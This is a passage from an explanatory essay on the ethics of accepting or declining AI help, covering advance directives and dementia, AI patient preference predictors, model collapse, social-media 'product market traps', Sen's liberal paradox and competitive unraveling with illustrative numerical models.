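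But many people never write a directive, and those who do are often vague. Ruth's Sunday rule was about avoiding help she didn't need, so it hardly covers a Sunday when she can't hold a pen. Relatives then have to guess, and they guessed wrong about a third of the time in a review of studies that used imaginary medical cases. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which relatives' own values seemed to influence what they recommended for patients with dementia.

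### Does Article 12 forbid deciding for someone else?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people equal recognition before the law. The disagreement about it concerns mental capacity and legal capacity, which e-Include explains. Mental capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and it can change with the day or with the support she gets. Legal capacity is her standing to sign contracts, marry, vote or consent to treatment. Most European legal systems have allowed people to lose legal capacity because they lack mental capacity.

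The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects this in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It says an impairment must never be a reason to deny legal capacity, and that countries must replace substitute decision-making with support. It defines substitute decision-making broadly, to include removing a person's legal capacity for even a single decision and any system that can appoint a decision-maker against her will.

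Governments have interpreted the article very differently. It never mentions guardianship, and it requires safeguards on measures that affect how people exercise their legal capacity. Some governments take this as permission to keep guardians if courts review them. The committee hasn't changed its position. A collection of its findings by the International Disability Alliance (2025) includes its concern about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland.

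The committee's view is hardest to apply to someone in a coma, who can't make a decision however much support she gets. The committee says others should then act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, rather than on her best interests. In practice this is close to substituted judgment, so for coma patients the dispute is partly about terminology.

People disagree about what to do when someone can express a wish but others think it will harm them. If Ruth, after her stroke, pushed away every draft and every visitor, a guardian could overrule her for her own good. Under the committee's approach, her family would have to keep trying to understand what she was telling them. Guardianship can silence people who could have made themselves understood, while support can become a relative making the decision in the person's name. Support seems the better place to start for most questions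 about AI help, because few of them are urgent and Ruth can change her mind later.

### Margo and the antibiotics

Sometimes a person has two clear wishes that conflict. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. To his surprise, he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

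The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about the harm in having more options) imagined that Margo, while healthy, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that he distinguished between experiential interests, such as the pleasure Margo gets from painting, and critical interests, which concern whether her life as a whole goes well by her own standards. The healthy Margo had a critical interest in not spending the end of her life in a way she found degrading. Dworkin believed that ignoring her decision would be crueler than letting her die.

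Dworkin's argument depends on the two Margos being one person. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* describes their wishes as competing interests within one life, so anyone acting for her has to resolve a conflict. He notes that under many theories of personal identity, a person does not survive severe, permanent dementia. If those theories are right, the healthy Margo signed away someone else's life, much as Parfit's young nobleman may have given away another man's estate.

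Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, sides with the present Margo. In her slides for a talk, *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons to limit such directives: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they predict badly what life with dementia will be like, and following the directives could harm people who are now living with it. Firlik's surprise is a small example of the second problem. If a medical student misjudged Margo's life until he met her, Margo could easily have misjudged it herself when she signed the directive.

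Margo's happiness doesn't settle the question either, because she may have spent years confused and frightened before Firlik met her. Someone who refuses treatment in advance may be thinking of years like those. But letting Margo die now can't spare her years that have already passed.

The same conflict has reached the Dutch courts in cases about euthanasia directives. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, notes that a Supreme Court verdict provisionally ended the legal debate about the status of directives but not the public debate. People still disagree about whether a former self may decide on the death of a later self who doesn't want to die.

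### A companion he once refused

Arthur, a retired history teacher, wrote at 70 that no AI should ever look after him or keep him company. At 82 he has advanced dementia and lives in a care home that provides AI companions. He talks to one about steam trains every afternoon. He laughs a lot, and he cries when the staff take it away.

On Dworkin's view, Arthur has a critical interest in keeping the promise he made to himself. Arthur thought that conversation with a machine was an imitation of friendship, and by that standard his life is going worse, however much he enjoys his afternoons with the companion. On Dresser's view, he turned down something he had never tried, when he couldn't know how lonely he would be. Removing the companion would make him miserable every day for the sake of a principle he no longer remembers.

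Neither view puts anyone's life at risk, so the home can experiment. For two weeks, a human visitor could come at three o'clock to talk with Arthur about trains. If he were just as happy, the home could respect both his old wish and his present one. If the home had no visitors to send, following his directive would leave him alone in his room, which he may never have intended.

It would help to know why he refused. If he was worried about nurses losing their jobs, his afternoon chats do little harm. If he was afraid of being fooled, it matters a lot whether he now believes that the companion is his dead brother. The home should at least make sure the companion never claims to be his brother. Staff should also not judge by his laughter alone, since a company could train a companion to keep residents talking. They could check whether he still goes into the garden and eats lunch with the others.

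Arthur's refusal also covered "looking after" him, which might include a sensor that detects falls. He doesn't notice the sensor, so removing it wouldn't make him unhappy, but without it a fall could leave him in pain on the floor all night. His present interests are a strong reason to keep it.

Arthur's old wishes should count for more where he now has little at stake. Suppose the company offers to copy his voice for a chatbot that his grandchildren can keep. He wouldn't notice either way, so refusing on his behalf would take nothing from him now and would respect what he believed for most of his life. Dresser's view seems stronger about the afternoons, and Dworkin's about copying his voice. Unlike a psychiatric patient with a self-binding directive, Arthur won't recover and say whether these decisions were right.

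### Can an AI predict what a patient would want?

Before AI chatbots became common, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical illnesses and study how their answers vary with traits such as age, religion and education. A program could then estimate what an unconscious patient would probably choose. Doctors might use the estimate to start a discussion, follow it unless relatives objected, or follow it unless there were compelling evidence against it.

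Critics objected to choosing a woman's treatment based on what people like her tend to want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a version that learns about the individual, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would further train a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, on her emails, posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about the decision they face.

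They illustrate the idea with a 26-year-old woman, S, who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The older predictor might report that most young women like S would refuse it, while the personalized one might infer from her own writing that she would want it. It would also try to predict how strongly she felt and how much she would want her family involved.

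Nobody had built such a system when Earp and colleagues proposed it. The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on aging. Their models predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Even the model that used only demographic data was more accurate than people's partners.

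That is useful evidence about one question, but 70.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time. Overall accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally, though one leads to unwanted treatment and the other to the death of someone who wanted to live.

Other results are harder to apply to patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which gives the same figure, explains that the 50 patients were synthetic, meaning researchers had generated their answers. When GPT-4 saw only five sample answers from a patient, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten samples, its accuracy reached 64%, and additional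 samples made little difference.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a more striking result. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build AI copies of them, which then answered general survey questions. The copies matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, a copy at that level would match 68% of that person's answers. The questions also weren't about medical treatment.

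### Objections to the digital twin

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the twin fails no matter what the patient has written. If S once emailed a friend about tube feeding, her family should read the email. They could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. That information is lost when the email becomes training data. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with what people tend to say, in a style that sounds like hers, and her husband would have no easy way to tell that the answer wasn't based on anything she wrote.

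Marchegiani would instead use AI to search S's messages and show her family the relevant ones word for word, with dates and sources. This seems a better first step than a prediction, because the family can judge the evidence. Earp and colleagues reply that a twin could also give reasons, for example by citing an old email in which a man said he would never want to live if he couldn't talk to his family. Someone would still have to check that the email exists.

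Marchegiani's proposal doesn't help patients who left no relevant messages. For them, a statistical guess may be better than a relative's guess, and it may be especially useful for those who have no relatives. But *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that guesses based on past records may repeat old injustices. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on those records could treat the result of that mistrust as the patient's own wish.

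*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found around 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. This limits relatives' predictions as much as an AI's. It is also hard to decide which wishes to predict. Earp and colleagues wouldn't want a twin to refuse an injection just because the patient was terrified of needles, so they want it to follow her deeper values. But whoever designs the twin then has to decide which of her wishes are deep, and might mistake a strange religious conviction for a fear if they don't share it.

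Even if a superintelligence could predict exactly what the healthy Margo and the present Margo would each say about the antibiotics, somebody would still have to choose between their answers.

A twin may be most useful before anyone falls ill. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the twin could draft a person's advance directive for her to correct. Ruth could then cross out what it got wrong and sign the rest, which would make the directive her decision. She could add what her assistant is allowed to do if she can't speak, such as reading her children's letters aloud but never answering them.

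### Helping someone say what she wants

Lena is 30, has an intellectual disability and uses about twenty words. The staff where she lives choose most of her meals and outings, and they usually mean well. She has never had a set of wishes she could write in a directive, so a twin would have almost nothing to learn from. She does have plenty of preferences now, but they are difficult to find out.

An AI could help Lena without choosing for her. It could show her photos of the swimming pool and the park, say a few simple words about each, and wait as long as she needs. Staff rarely have time to do this ten times a day. It could also record that she pushes the plate away whenever there is fish. Existing tools are more abstract. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to people by presenting them with scenarios, but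 scenarios would probably confuse Lena.

The danger is that the AI will attribute to her things she did not mean to say. This happened with facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand as they typed. Families were overjoyed by the fluent messages. But in controlled tests in the 1990s, when the helper and the disabled person saw different pictures, the typed answers matched the helper's picture. The helpers had been writing the messages, mostly without knowing it.

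A language model that turns Lena's "pool" into "I would love to go swimming today, because it relaxes me" could make the same mistake. Her carers can test for this by showing her something the AI hasn't seen and asking her about it through the AI. They can swap the positions of the photos to check that she isn't just touching whichever one is on the left. She also needs a way to answer "neither," or every answer will look like a preference for one of the options.

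If she passes these tests, she should be able to set her own level of help in small ways. For example, she can understand a big red button that makes the AI stop talking, and use it whenever she likes. She may never be able to decide which company should hold her data, and someone she trusts will have to help her decide or decide for her. But the staff shouldn't treat that as a reason to keep choosing her outings.

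### People who haven't been born

None of the usual standards for deciding on someone's behalf fits Ruth's great-grandchildren, who will inherit schools, hospitals and habits shaped by how much AI help people accept now. They can't point at a photo to show what they want, and they have left no instructions and made no choices from which anyone could guess their wishes. Acting in their best interests would require knowing what sort of life will suit them, which will partly depend on what they inherit.

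They will probably approve of it, too. If nobody has read a map for fifty years, few people will miss the skill, and we will learn as little from their contentment as from Martin's. So it seems wiser to ask what they could still change if they disliked it.

A future government could quickly change a default, as long as the people living under the new one could cope, but skills that people learn mainly from each other are much harder to restore. Suppose a country needs 1,000 surgeons who can operate without AI, and each one can train two more every five years. Ignoring retirements, a country with 100 such surgeons would have enough in 15 years, while a country with 10 would need 25. Losing the first 90 therefore adds ten years to the recovery, but if the last 10 are lost too, the country has to relearn surgery from books and videos.

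This suggests that keeping a few people practicing each important skill matters more than making everyone practice all of them. A country could pay some surgeons to operate unaided every month and some teachers to run classes without AI. Public offices could keep a pension application process that a human clerk fully understands. They would have to use it regularly, since a procedure left unused for twenty years may not work. All of this costs money, and some of it will preserve skills that no one wants, because nobody knows which skills people will want in 2100.

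A superintelligence would change which losses matter. It could presumably teach surgery to anyone who asked, even if no human surgeon were left. But if it also ran the courts, the food supply and the schools, people might not manage even a week without it while they decided whether to keep it. To leave their descendants a real choice, they would need to keep enough human skill and authority to replace it in at least one area at a time, and to try this occasionally.

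People who decline help now may do some of this work unintentionally. A doctor who still diagnoses patients by herself because she enjoys it could one day be the only person who can teach diagnosis.

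## How does one person's choice affect other people?

That doctor might help strangers in fifty years, but next week she might miss a tumor that an AI would have found, and her patient would suffer from a choice he didn't make. A *spillover* is an effect of one person's choice on other people. The table with five people did not include spillovers. They can come from *decliners*, who choose little or no AI help in some area, or from *adopters*, who accept it.

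### Ruth's father and Ruth's friend

Frank is 84 and a poor driver. His car can drive itself, but he likes driving and switches this feature off. Suppose drivers like Frank seriously injure someone once in 200 years of driving, and automated cars once in 5,000. A town with 200 such drivers would have one serious injury a year if they all drove themselves, and one every 25 years if they all let their cars drive. Many of the injured would be cyclists and pedestrians who had no say in the drivers' choice.

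Frank also won't let an AI pay his bills or sort his pills. He can no longer do either reliably, so Ruth does both, which takes her about 200 hours a year. Frank has chosen Ruth's help over the AI's, though he thinks he has declined help. People who use AI can burden others too. If a colleague has an AI turn three points into a twelve-page memo, he saves an hour, but everyone else has to read the whole memo.

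Frank takes his tax return to a human adviser, whose office costs $120,000 a year to run and has 600 clients paying $200 each. If half of them start using an AI, the rest will have to pay $400 each. Some of those will then leave too, and eventually the office will close. The people who left only wanted a cheaper tax return, but Frank has lost his adviser because the office could stay open only while enough other people used it.

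Suppose Clara used to phone her friend Ruth every Thursday to talk about her divorce. Clara now tells an AI instead, at any hour and without worrying about being boring. Ruth hears the news weeks late and misses being the person Clara called. But Clara may be better company when they meet, because she no longer spends the whole evening talking about her ex-husband.

### When AI learns from AI

The last kind of spillover affects what everyone knows. Suppose walkers describe mountain paths on a website. Some start asking an AI to write their descriptions, and it draws partly on older ones. Developers then train the next AI on the website. If a flood washes away a bridge, fewer and fewer descriptions will mention that the bridge is gone, and a walker who never uses AI may not find out until she reaches the river.

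*Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when developers train AI on the output of earlier AI. Rare material tends to disappear first. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when people can choose whether to contribute to the problem.

In the model, people work in pairs, and each person can do their share by hand, have an AI do it, or do nothing. Each partner gets half the value of whatever either contributes. In one of the paper's examples, a share done by hand is worth 4.5 and takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2. With AI, the loss is only 1.5. The AI's work is also worth 4.5 at first, but its value falls as more people use AI, and would be only 2.5 if everyone did.

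Without AI, each person gets 2.25 from their own work and 2.25 from their partner's, minus 2 for effort, which leaves 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and gets 3. Others copy her until half of them use AI. By then the AI's work is worth 3.5, so a user's half is 1.75. That is 0.5 less than she would get from her own work by hand, which cancels out the effort she saves. Everyone, including people who still work by hand, now gets 2.25 on average, down from 2.5.

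No one gains by going back to working by hand, because half the improvement would go to their partner. The average payoff rises slightly from 2.5 until one person in eight uses AI, falls back to 2.5 at one in four, and keeps falling after that, so judging the technology by its first users would be misleading.

Baumann and colleagues prove that everybody ends up worse off whenever people would have done the work without AI and the population settles into a mixture of human and AI work. People who work by hand get the same from their own work as before, but less on average from their partners. In a stable mixture, AI users do no better than people who work by hand, so they lose too.

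The results are better for work that people wouldn't otherwise do, such as writing summaries of routine meetings. In the paper's example, this work is worth 3.5, so half its value doesn't cover the effort of doing it by hand. The table gives each person's average payoff in the long run:

| Type of work | No AI | AI gets slightly worse with use | AI gets much worse with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would do it anyway | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.25 |
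| Nobody would do it without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 0.375 |

In the bottom right case, only a quarter of people use AI. The rest do nothing, yet they gain just as much because they share in what the users produce. People who use AI can therefore also help those who decline it.

Habits can make the losses larger. In another version of the model, people do both kinds of work and must use the same method for both. People who use AI because it is good for meeting summaries then also use it for poetry, where it does harm. Personal settings that vary by area would help, provided people can keep to them.

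The model includes no data on how fast AI gets worse, and it assumes that AI work is never better than human work. That assumption is already doubtful for some tasks and would be false of a superintelligence. Developers can also choose their training data. AI systems have improved quickly since 2022 while AI-written text has spread, so if model collapse has done any damage, other progress has so far outweighed it. Baumann and colleagues reply that early effects may be too subtle to notice but still build up into large losses.

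### Paying to get rid of TikTok

Ruth can live without Clara's calls, but a product can become so common that people use it mainly because being without it is miserable. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a *product market trap*: people feel pressured to use something because others do, though they would prefer that it didn't exist. The researchers tested for this trap with more than 1,000 American college students.

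Students who used TikTok or Instagram first said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then answered the same question assuming that the researchers would also ask all the other participants at their university to deactivate for money. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants, including themselves, to deactivate together. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers planned to make some of these offers for real, at randomly chosen prices, to people whose answers implied that they would accept.

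| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if the others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

The $55 in the first row is how much better off the average user is with TikTok than as the only person without it. That figure alone doesn't show that TikTok benefits her overall, because TikTok itself has made not using it worse. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, she is at about −$24 when everyone has it, and leaving alone would put her at −$79. She is therefore willing to pay $55 for access, although she would prefer a campus without TikTok.

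This also gives companies an incentive to make life worse for people who don't use their product, since that can increase demand without improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out, for example, that TikTok doesn't let people without an account read the comments on videos.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users wanted everyone to leave for four weeks, compared with 46% of Instagram users. An earlier version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), reports a main sample of 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users, but only 25 people who didn't use Instagram. Many users also refused to take part, some because they didn't want to be without their account while their friends still had theirs.

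Even for TikTok, only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it. Some of them may have wanted a month off but not a permanent end to the app.

Students might also pay to switch off TikTok just because they disapprove of it. When the researchers asked other students about map apps, only 5% wanted a world without them, so students weren't simply hostile to phones. They may still have disliked TikTok in particular. Among users who wanted their platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram but only 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

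Many uses of AI are more like maps than like TikTok. Ruth's tax return doesn't get harder when her neighbor uses AI for his, and she wouldn't lose touch with friends if she stopped using the tax program. The students were also young adults thinking about four weeks on one campus, so we can't infer much about Frank from the dollar amounts.

Parents may feel they have to buy AI for their children's schoolwork because other families use it, even if they would prefer that no one did. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found that social pressure increased parents' demand for AI for their children. In a survey of about 2,000 parents of teenagers, described in Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, parents would pay over 60% more for a subscription if 80% of local teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Those who read that AI could harm learning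 were more likely to support a ban in schools but offered just as much for the subscription. However, these amounts don't show whether parents would pay for AI to disappear.

### Two people who care too much about each other's poems

Trapped students want a say in what other people do, and so do people who simply disapprove of each other. Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that when people have such wishes, a society can't always respect both personal freedom and unanimous wishes.

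Nora and her brother Otto write poems in the evening. Nora thinks AI poetry is a disgrace, while Otto thinks that writing without AI is silly. Both care about their own method, but they care even more about converting the other. They rank the four possible outcomes from best (1) to worst (4):

| Who uses AI | Nora's ranking | Otto's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 |
| Only Nora | 2 | 2 |
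| Only Otto | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

If they choose freely, only Otto uses AI. But both would prefer that only Nora used it. Each would then have to write in a way they hate, but would accept that for the satisfaction of seeing the other have to do so too.

Suppose someone wants a rule for ranking the outcomes that respects everybody's freedom. If Otto isn't using AI, Nora should be able to decide whether she does, and she would rather not, so "neither" must rank above "only Nora." If Nora isn't using AI, Otto should be able to decide for himself, and he would rather use it, so "only Otto" must rank above "neither." But both of them prefer "only Nora" to "only Otto," so a rule that respects unanimous wishes must rank "only Nora" higher. The ranking then goes in a circle, so none of these three outcomes can be best. "Both" can't be best either, because if Otto is using AI, Nora should still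 be free not to, so "only Otto" must rank above "both."

Sen's theorem is that no rule for ranking outcomes can do three things at once: work for any preferences people might have, rank one outcome above another when everybody prefers it, and let at least two people each decide at least one personal matter.

One reply is that people should be free to trade away their rights. The philosopher Allan Gibbard revised the theory in 1974 to allow this, so Nora could promise to use AI if Otto promised to stop. But each would want to cheat in private, so someone would have to check on them every evening. Sen thought freedom may depend less on finding the right rule than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

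That seems the better lesson for settings. Unanimity is usually a very good reason to do something, because nobody objects. But Nora and Otto agree only because each wants to interfere in the other's evening, and the conflict would disappear if they stopped wanting to. A student who misses parties because everyone arranges them on Instagram has a different complaint, since she would still miss them even if she fully respected her friends' choices.

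### When is a spillover a reason for a limit?

Mill's principle that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others is useless if disapproval counts as harm, since someone disapproves of almost everything. Many people feel injured by conduct they merely dislike, but Mill argued that their wish to stop it doesn't count equally with the other person's wish to continue, just as a thief's wish to take a purse doesn't count equally with the owner's wish to keep it. He thought society could interfere only when conduct caused definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to other people, and that even then interfering might do more harm than good.

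Frank's driving is the easiest case for a limit because a cyclist's broken leg is a more serious harm than an offense to her opinions. The limit can also be narrow, because the danger comes from his driving rather than from his refusal of AI. He could stop driving and take the bus, and still refuse all AI help. Mill drew a similar line when he wrote that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

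It is harder to decide how much risk to others should justify a limit. If automated cars injured someone once in 5,000 years of driving and good human drivers once in 1,000, the good drivers would be five times as dangerous as the cars, though people don't generally consider them reckless today. With a superintelligence, almost anything a person did for someone else, from cooking to surgery, would be riskier than letting the AI do it. If every avoidable risk justified a limit, people would have little right left to decline AI help. A fixed standard, like the one in a driving test, would leave more room for choice than a comparison with the best available machine. But people might reasonably raise the standard as safer methods became cheap, as they have done with seat belts.

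Ruth's 200 hours are a real burden, but she is free to stop doing Frank's bills, even if he refuses the AI. In practice she may feel that she can't let him miss his heart pills, so his choice partly depends on her being too kind to say no. That is a good reason for Frank to reconsider, but a weak reason to force him. It would be different if he were looking after a grandchild and refused help he needed to keep the child safe. Mill thought society could hold people to their duties to others even when it had no right to tell them how to live.

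Clara has no duty to confide in Ruth. A rule that made her call Ruth instead of confiding in an AI would give Ruth an unwilling friend and take away the only listener some lonely people have. Frank can't insist that 300 strangers keep paying his tax adviser either, although a town might decide to pay for some human services.

Mill's principle is hard to apply to model collapse and product market traps because no single person does much damage. One walker's AI-written description won't ruin a website, and one student's TikTok account won't isolate anybody. The combined damage can still be large, as with exhaust fumes, so there may be a case for a shared rule. But it makes more sense to aim that rule at the cause of the damage. Developers can decide what they train on and companies can decide what they hide from non-users, so rules for them could reduce the harm without restricting what Ruth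 does on Sunday. A complete ban would also hurt people who like the product, including many of the TikTok users who didn't want their campus to switch it off.

Any account of the harm that people do to others by using AI should also include the good. If Frank let the car drive, cyclists would be safer without paying anything. A nurse who leaves her paperwork to an AI may have more time for patients who would never use one, and a deaf student can read a transcript that a classmate's AI made. Limiting AI help to protect one group can take such benefits away from other people, who may never know what they lost.

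It is less clear whether failing to provide a benefit counts as harm. The medical researcher who turns down the AI's cure isn't making anyone ill. Mill accepted that people can harm others by doing nothing, and that society may sometimes make them act, for example to save a life. But he thought society should be much more cautious about forcing people to act than about stopping them from causing harm. The researcher could reasonably be free to continue her own research, but not to stop anyone else from asking the AI.

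Mill also thought that although the winner of a competitive examination gains at the loser's expense, the loser has no right to protection unless the winner used force or fraud. By that standard, someone who declines AI help and loses her job to a rival with a better AI has no complaint against him.

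## Can anyone afford to decline help when competitors accept it?

A person who has no complaint against her rivals still has to decide whether to use AI herself. Vera, a hypothetical copywriter, likes to write without it. If other copywriters use AI to send three drafts by Friday, clients will start to expect three from everyone. Vera can still send one, but she will lose clients. If she starts using AI too, declining it becomes a little harder for the next copywriter.

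*Competitive unraveling* is a process in which each person who accepts help puts those who decline at a greater disadvantage, until few or none decline. It is a problem for personal settings because it can happen without anyone taking the choice away. Even if every copywriter is free to choose her own level of help, they might all end up choosing the same one.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose using AI is worth 2 to every copywriter, and working without it is worth a different amount to each, spread evenly from 0 to 10. A copywriter who declines AI also loses clients as others adopt it. Her loss is *r* times the share of copywriters who use AI, where *r* is the strength of the competition.

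If *r* is 0, only the 20% who value unaided work at less than 2 will use AI, and their choice affects nobody else.

Now let *r* be 5. The same 20% adopt first, so each decliner loses 5 × 0.2 = 1. Declining is now better only for people who value working without AI at more than 3, so adoption rises to 30%. That raises the loss to 1.5 and adoption to 35%. The steps keep getting smaller, and adoption settles at 40%. The remaining 60% each lose 2 but value unaided work enough to keep declining.

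If *r* is 8, adoption goes from 20% to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%, reaches 89% after ten rounds, and stops only when everyone has adopted. Vera values working without AI at 7, which is what she gets when nobody uses it. She holds out for five rounds, but when 67% of her competitors use AI, she loses 5.4 by declining and is left with 1.6. She would get 2 by adopting, so she adopts.

| Strength of competition | Share using AI in the end | Average result | Share worse off than if nobody used AI |
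|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0% | 5 | – |
| *r* = 0 | 20% | 5.2 | None |
| *r* = 5 | 40% | 3.8 | 80% |
| *r* = 8 | 100% | 2 | 80% |

Four in five copywriters end up worse off whether *r* is 5 or 8, but they lose much less when *r* is 5. In that case, Vera would keep declining help and have 5 of her original 7 left.

Each equal step up in competition also raises adoption by more than the last. The final share of adopters is 2 divided by (10 − *r*), so it is 50% when *r* is 6, 67% when *r* is 7 and 100% when *r* is 8. A profession could have some decliners for years and then lose all of them after a modest increase in competition.

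The result depends on the numbers. If a few copywriters valued unaided work at 20, they would never adopt, because they couldn't lose more than 8. If some clients paid extra for human writing as it became rarer, *r* could be negative. At −5, adoption would stop at about 13%.

### Rat races and hockey helmets

Economists studied similar problems long before chatbots. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) considers workers whose employer can see how fast they work but not how able they are. Abler workers work faster than they would like, because otherwise the employer would mistake them for less able workers and pay them less.

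Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found a version of this in large law firms. The partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote young lawyers who are inclined to work very hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they look at the hours each lawyer bills to clients. As a result, the young lawyers work inefficiently long hours.

In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank uses two choices to explain which kinds of competition cause the waste. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house, which is bigger than their neighbors'. The second is between four weeks of vacation while others have six and two weeks while others have one. Here, most would rather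 have the four weeks. People care more about their rank in housing than in vacation, so they will tend to work too much in order to buy bigger houses.

A *positional advantage* is the benefit of being ahead of others, and it disappears when everyone catches up. Frank compares the competition for such advantages to an arms race in which two rival countries both buy more weapons, leaving neither safer and both with less to spend at home. He points out that the race happens only because rank matters more for weapons than for domestic spending. If it mattered equally for both, neither country would gain by moving money from one to the other.

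Many people in a race like this would welcome a rule that stopped it. Ice hockey players used to skate without helmets when the choice was theirs, but according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), they almost always favored a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who called it foolish not to wear a helmet but went without one "because the other guys don't." Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, while others feared ridicule. Don Awrey, who had seen a fellow player's terrible head injury, declared that he would wear a helmet from then on, but according to Schelling, Boston's televised games showed that he didn't.

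Schelling distinguished bad outcomes that people can escape by simply agreeing on something better, because nobody then wants to deviate, from those that require an enforceable agreement, because each person gains by breaking it. The copywriters need an enforceable agreement when *r* is 8. Suppose the four in five who would be better off without AI all promise not to use it. The other fifth still use it, so each decliner loses 1.6, and everyone who values unaided work at less than 3.6 does better by breaking her promise. Once those copywriters break their promises, the rest follow in the same order as before.

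A rule can also change how people judge someone for a choice. Wearing a helmet may make a baseball batter look timid if he chooses to, but not if his league requires it. Similarly, Vera's clients might see her refusal to use AI as stubbornness, but they wouldn't if no copywriter were allowed to use it.

### What parents would pay

The experiments with parents and AI subscriptions are the most direct test of whether AI creates this kind of pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited parents of 13- to 18-year-olds through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The two main experiments, in spring 2025, included 1,992 parents. The first had 993, all in the United States, and the second also included parents in Britain and Canada.

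Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. They gave four answers, one for each scenario in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. As in the study of TikTok, randomly drawn prices gave people a reason to answer honestly, and one parent in a hundred received either the subscription or money. The researchers used the answer for the scenario closest to actual use in the parent's area.

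In the first experiment, parents offered $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. That is about $11 more when 80% of teenagers use AI than when 20% do, an increase of over 60%.

All the parents in that experiment read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read about the lower test scores in the Turkish experiment with GPT-4. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on students' skills, but offered only 36 cents less on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of these parents, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

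The researchers expected this from a rat race. A parent who thinks AI harms learning has good reason to want everyone to stop using it, but if only her child stops, he may fall behind. As one parent wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers."

The second experiment, however, left out the sentence about AI's benefits, and parents who read about the risk then offered $4.22 less, a drop of nearly a fifth. They also responded about a third less to what other teenagers were doing. So a warning can reduce demand, at least when nobody mentions the benefits, but most parents presumably hear about both.

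Only some of the parents who wanted a ban but still let their child use AI gave falling behind as their reason. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release about the study, gives the figure as around 20% of parents, but the researchers asked this question only of the 458 parents in this group. Falling behind was the most common answer. Others said that their child used AI only outside schoolwork, or that they couldn't control its use.

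### Did parents think that popular AI must be good AI?

Parents could also have offered more without being in a rat race, if they took other families' choices as a sign of quality, as people do with a crowded restaurant. The researchers reasoned that parents who learned from others in this way should become less keen on a ban when they heard that many teenagers used AI.

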